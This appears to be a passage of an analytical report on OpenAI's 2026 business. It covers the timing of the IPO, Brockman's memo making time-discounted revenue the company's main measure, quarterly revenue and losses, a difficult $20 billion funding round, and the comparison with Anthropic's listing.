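By spring, however, Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar thought OpenAI would not be ready in 2026, according to a report by The Information summarized in Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*. She also doubted that slowing revenue growth could support his $600 billion infrastructure plan, and OpenAI had reportedly left her out of important discussions about infrastructure and capital. In public, she continued preparing for a listing. She told CNBC in April that OpenAI might reserve some of its shares for individual investors, according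 to Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026).

If The Information was right, the fourth-quarter listing was more of a goal than a firm deadline when OpenAI made its cuts. The cuts could still have been meant to help the company prepare to list, and Friar, as finance chief, would have had good reason to welcome them given her doubts.

On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This procedure lets the regulator review the document and ask for changes before it becomes public, and the company can still wait or withdraw. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not decided when to list, and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it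 was still private. SpaceX and Anthropic had already filed, and the three companies together were worth about $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

Two days later, reporters learned that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, he wrote that progress on AI that can improve itself might change the world in surprising ways, and that OpenAI might be better off private while that happened. But the enormous cost of data centers, he wrote, could make it list sooner. He also announced that employees would be able to sell shares at $687.69 each, which would let them turn some of their pay into cash before an IPO.

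The Decoder suggested a less flattering explanation. Anthropic was growing faster, OpenAI was still losing money, and an early listing could have forced OpenAI to accept a lower valuation. Altman's explanation and The Decoder's can both be true, but The Decoder's has more support. OpenAI had signaled it might wait until 2027 to get a higher price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*.

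In August Friar told a staff meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing quickly. Two people familiar with her comments described them to CNBC. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the money from the spring round let OpenAI choose when to list. In January OpenAI's executives had worried privately that Anthropic would list first, but Friar told staff not to mind if it did.

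When asked at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 4 whether OpenAI would be ready for an IPO in 2027, Brockman said he thought so, according to 金融界's *OpenAI总裁确认2027年上市* (2026). By early December, the Financial Times was reporting that the company had pushed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

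The listing that reporters had linked to the March cuts was therefore delayed by at least several months. OpenAI kept the cuts anyway, and did not bring back the Sora app or adult mode when the pressure of a 2026 listing eased. This suggests that it did not make the cuts only to look better to investors in the fourth quarter.

### Brockman's memo on revenue

On December 3, Brockman sent staff a memo that tied their choice of projects to the listing. OpenAI would stop treating the number of users as its most important measure and use "time-discounted revenue" instead. Employees were to consider how a project would affect revenue before pursuing it. Bloomberg saw the memo, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) summarizes it in detail in Chinese.

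Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" and wrote that they "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). That step might be buying a subscription or seeing an advertisement.

Time discounting means treating money as worth less the later it arrives. If a project will bring in a sum R after t years, and the company discounts the future at a yearly rate r, the sum's value today is

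R ÷ (1 + r)^t.

OpenAI has not published the rate it uses. The table applies two possible rates to a project that brings in $100 million in a single payment:

| When the $100 million arrives | Value today at 10% a year | Value today at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In six months | $95 million | $82 million |
| In two years | $83 million | $44 million |
| In ten years | $39 million | $2 million |

At a discount rate of 10%, which many ordinary companies might use, the two-year project has to bring in only about 15% more than the six-month project to be equally attractive. At 50%, it has to bring in 84% more. Discounting alone therefore strongly favors short projects only if the rate is high. Brockman seems to have had something like a high rate in mind, since he wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for a shorter period, such as six months. By the time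 a product that takes two years to build reaches the market, a competitor's model may already be able to do the same job.

He made an exception for some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs. He needed one because new drugs commonly take a decade or more to reach patients, and at a high discount rate hardly any income that far away would justify starting the work (see the last row of the table).

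He also promised to keep OpenAI's general reasoning models among the best in the industry. This promise is less of an exception, because he expected those models to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users and still planned to add more.

One weakness of the new measure is that it counts revenue without subtracting costs. Suppose two projects each bring in $100 million within six months, but one needs $20 million of computing power and the other needs $120 million. They score the same, although the second loses money. Brockman partly dealt with this by writing that using compute more efficiently would leave more for work that earns money. That makes sense for a company with too few chips, but staff would still have to compare the projects' costs separately.

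The memo is more explicit about the listing than anything OpenAI said when it closed Sora. Brockman expected "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" once the company was public. He told staff to accept the pressures of "running a disciplined business" and to resist any that got in the way of OpenAI's mission (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*).

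It is good evidence of how a coming IPO influenced priorities in December, but weaker evidence about March, because OpenAI had different problems by then. On the day Brockman sent the memo, the Journal reported that the company's revenue had stopped growing. Disappointing sales would have been a reason to emphasize revenue even without a planned IPO.

### Revenue and losses

In the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the refocus, OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web. The first-quarter loss of nearly $7 billion that Rolfes gave is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. Brockman later called the first half of the year quite difficult, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

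Growth was much faster in the third quarter. OpenAI said its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in those three months. *Sarah Friar*, a page of interview summaries on the website CEOInterviews.AI, gives total annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September, up 77% from the end of June. The page is partly machine-made, but its figures imply about $28 billion in June, which is consistent with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year.

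In November Brockman said that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from business customers, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. If their share was just over half, it is possible to estimate how the two sides of the company grew:

| Annualized revenue | March | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | about $10 billion | about $12.5 billion | about $25 billion |
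| Consumers, advertising and other | about $14 billion | about $15.5 billion | about $25 billion |
| Total | about $24 billion | about $28 billion | about $50 billion |

In March OpenAI expected business revenue to catch up with consumer revenue by the end of the year, and it seems to have reached that goal early. Catching up was the clearest aim of Simo's strategy.

The rest of the company grew too, by about 60% in the third quarter on this estimate. By December OpenAI had 100 million paying subscribers, or one in 12 weekly users, up from one in 18 in March. That increase also counts in favor of Simo's plan.

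Codex reached 20 million weekly users by August, according to slides Friar showed staff. OpenAI had reported more than five million in early July, just as it merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, so some of the increase may have come from ChatGPT desktop users gaining easier access to Codex.

Growth then stopped, and annualized revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, people familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Journal. That was about 20% below the company's internal target, which must therefore have been around $62 billion. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company expected, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026).

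The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 until November, so it can't explain October's flat sales. A shortage of chips could have contributed, since OpenAI had stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers in September.

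Annualized revenue is also a poor measure of small changes. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI told investors in September the figure would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before. The company would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number. The internal target may also have been too optimistic, so missing it is less informative than two months without growth.

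OpenAI's operating loss rose again in the third quarter, to $13.5 billion, bringing the nine-month total to about $35 billion, compared with $20.9 billion in all of 2025. Landymore also reports that revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. If that refers to money booked in each quarter, OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and lost roughly $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.84 in the second.

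### The $20 billion funding round and Anthropic's IPO

In September OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investor demand fell short, and it lowered the goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and extended the deadline, people familiar with the fundraising told the Financial Times. A financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients was interested and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. According to Landymore, investors complained that OpenAI's finances were hard to understand and that it was spending cash too quickly.

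OpenAI does not urgently need the money. It had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for nearly three years at the 2026 rate of cash use, $45 billion a year. Another $20 billion would add only about five months. That rate is likely to rise, however, because the company has committed to about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. The difficult round matters more as an early sign of what public investors might pay.

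The reduced valuation is still 47% above March's $852 billion. It is also just above $1.2 trillion, the IPO valuation that one investor had said would be needed for the spring round to make sense. Investors who bought in March would have a large gain on paper if OpenAI finds enough buyers at the new price.

Anthropic was well ahead by then. It had second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion and a small operating profit. In November it went public, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected. By December 4 the shares were trading 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

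An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." People who want to own part of a leading AI developer can now buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange, read its accounts every quarter and sell whenever they like. OpenAI is offering shares that are harder to sell, and its losses are larger. Forlini is more hopeful and says the rise in Anthropic's shares could help OpenAI if it improves its business and times its listing well. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times as saying it was too soon to conclude that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

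### How much the March decisions explain

OpenAI's strategy changed little from April to November, but its revenue grew slowly in the second quarter, quickly in the third and hardly at all in the next two months. Something other than the strategy must explain a good part of the difference, most likely new models. OpenAI told investors that growth had picked up after it released several models in July. It also released ChatGPT Work that month. The refocus probably helped OpenAI finish ChatGPT Work, but researchers had started on the models well before Simo's speech.

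The projects that OpenAI cut were also small compared with its later revenue growth. Even if Sora's chips supported another $1.2 billion of sales a year, that would be less than 5% of the roughly $26 billion that OpenAI added to its annualized revenue between March and September.

AI companies charge developers by the token, a short piece of text, and the industry's average price had dropped 35% since late June to about $0.59 per million tokens, according to 金融界. After a drop that size, a company has to sell 54% more tokens to keep its revenue the same. OpenAI had cut the prices of two of its models in response to cheaper competitors, including Chinese ones. A narrower strategy doesn't protect OpenAI from falling prices, and it may have increased the company's exposure, since programmers and businesses watch token prices more closely than people who chat with ChatGPT do.

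AI stocks fell in the autumn as investors questioned the industry's spending and expected stricter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The decline would have made OpenAI's funding round harder even if its sales had met their target.

Anthropic is the closest available comparison, because it sold similar products to the same customers under the same conditions. It had focused on coding and business from early on, and it grew faster than OpenAI and lost far less money. That supports Simo's view of where the money was. But OpenAI might not get the same result by changing course in 2026, because Anthropic already had the customers and didn't have to fund a free service with hundreds of millions of users.

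The third-quarter results don't prove that the retreat increased OpenAI's revenue from businesses. If the company had kept Sora, released adult mode and continued its other projects, it might have earned less from businesses that quarter, or about as much, since it would have had the same best models and most of the same computing power.
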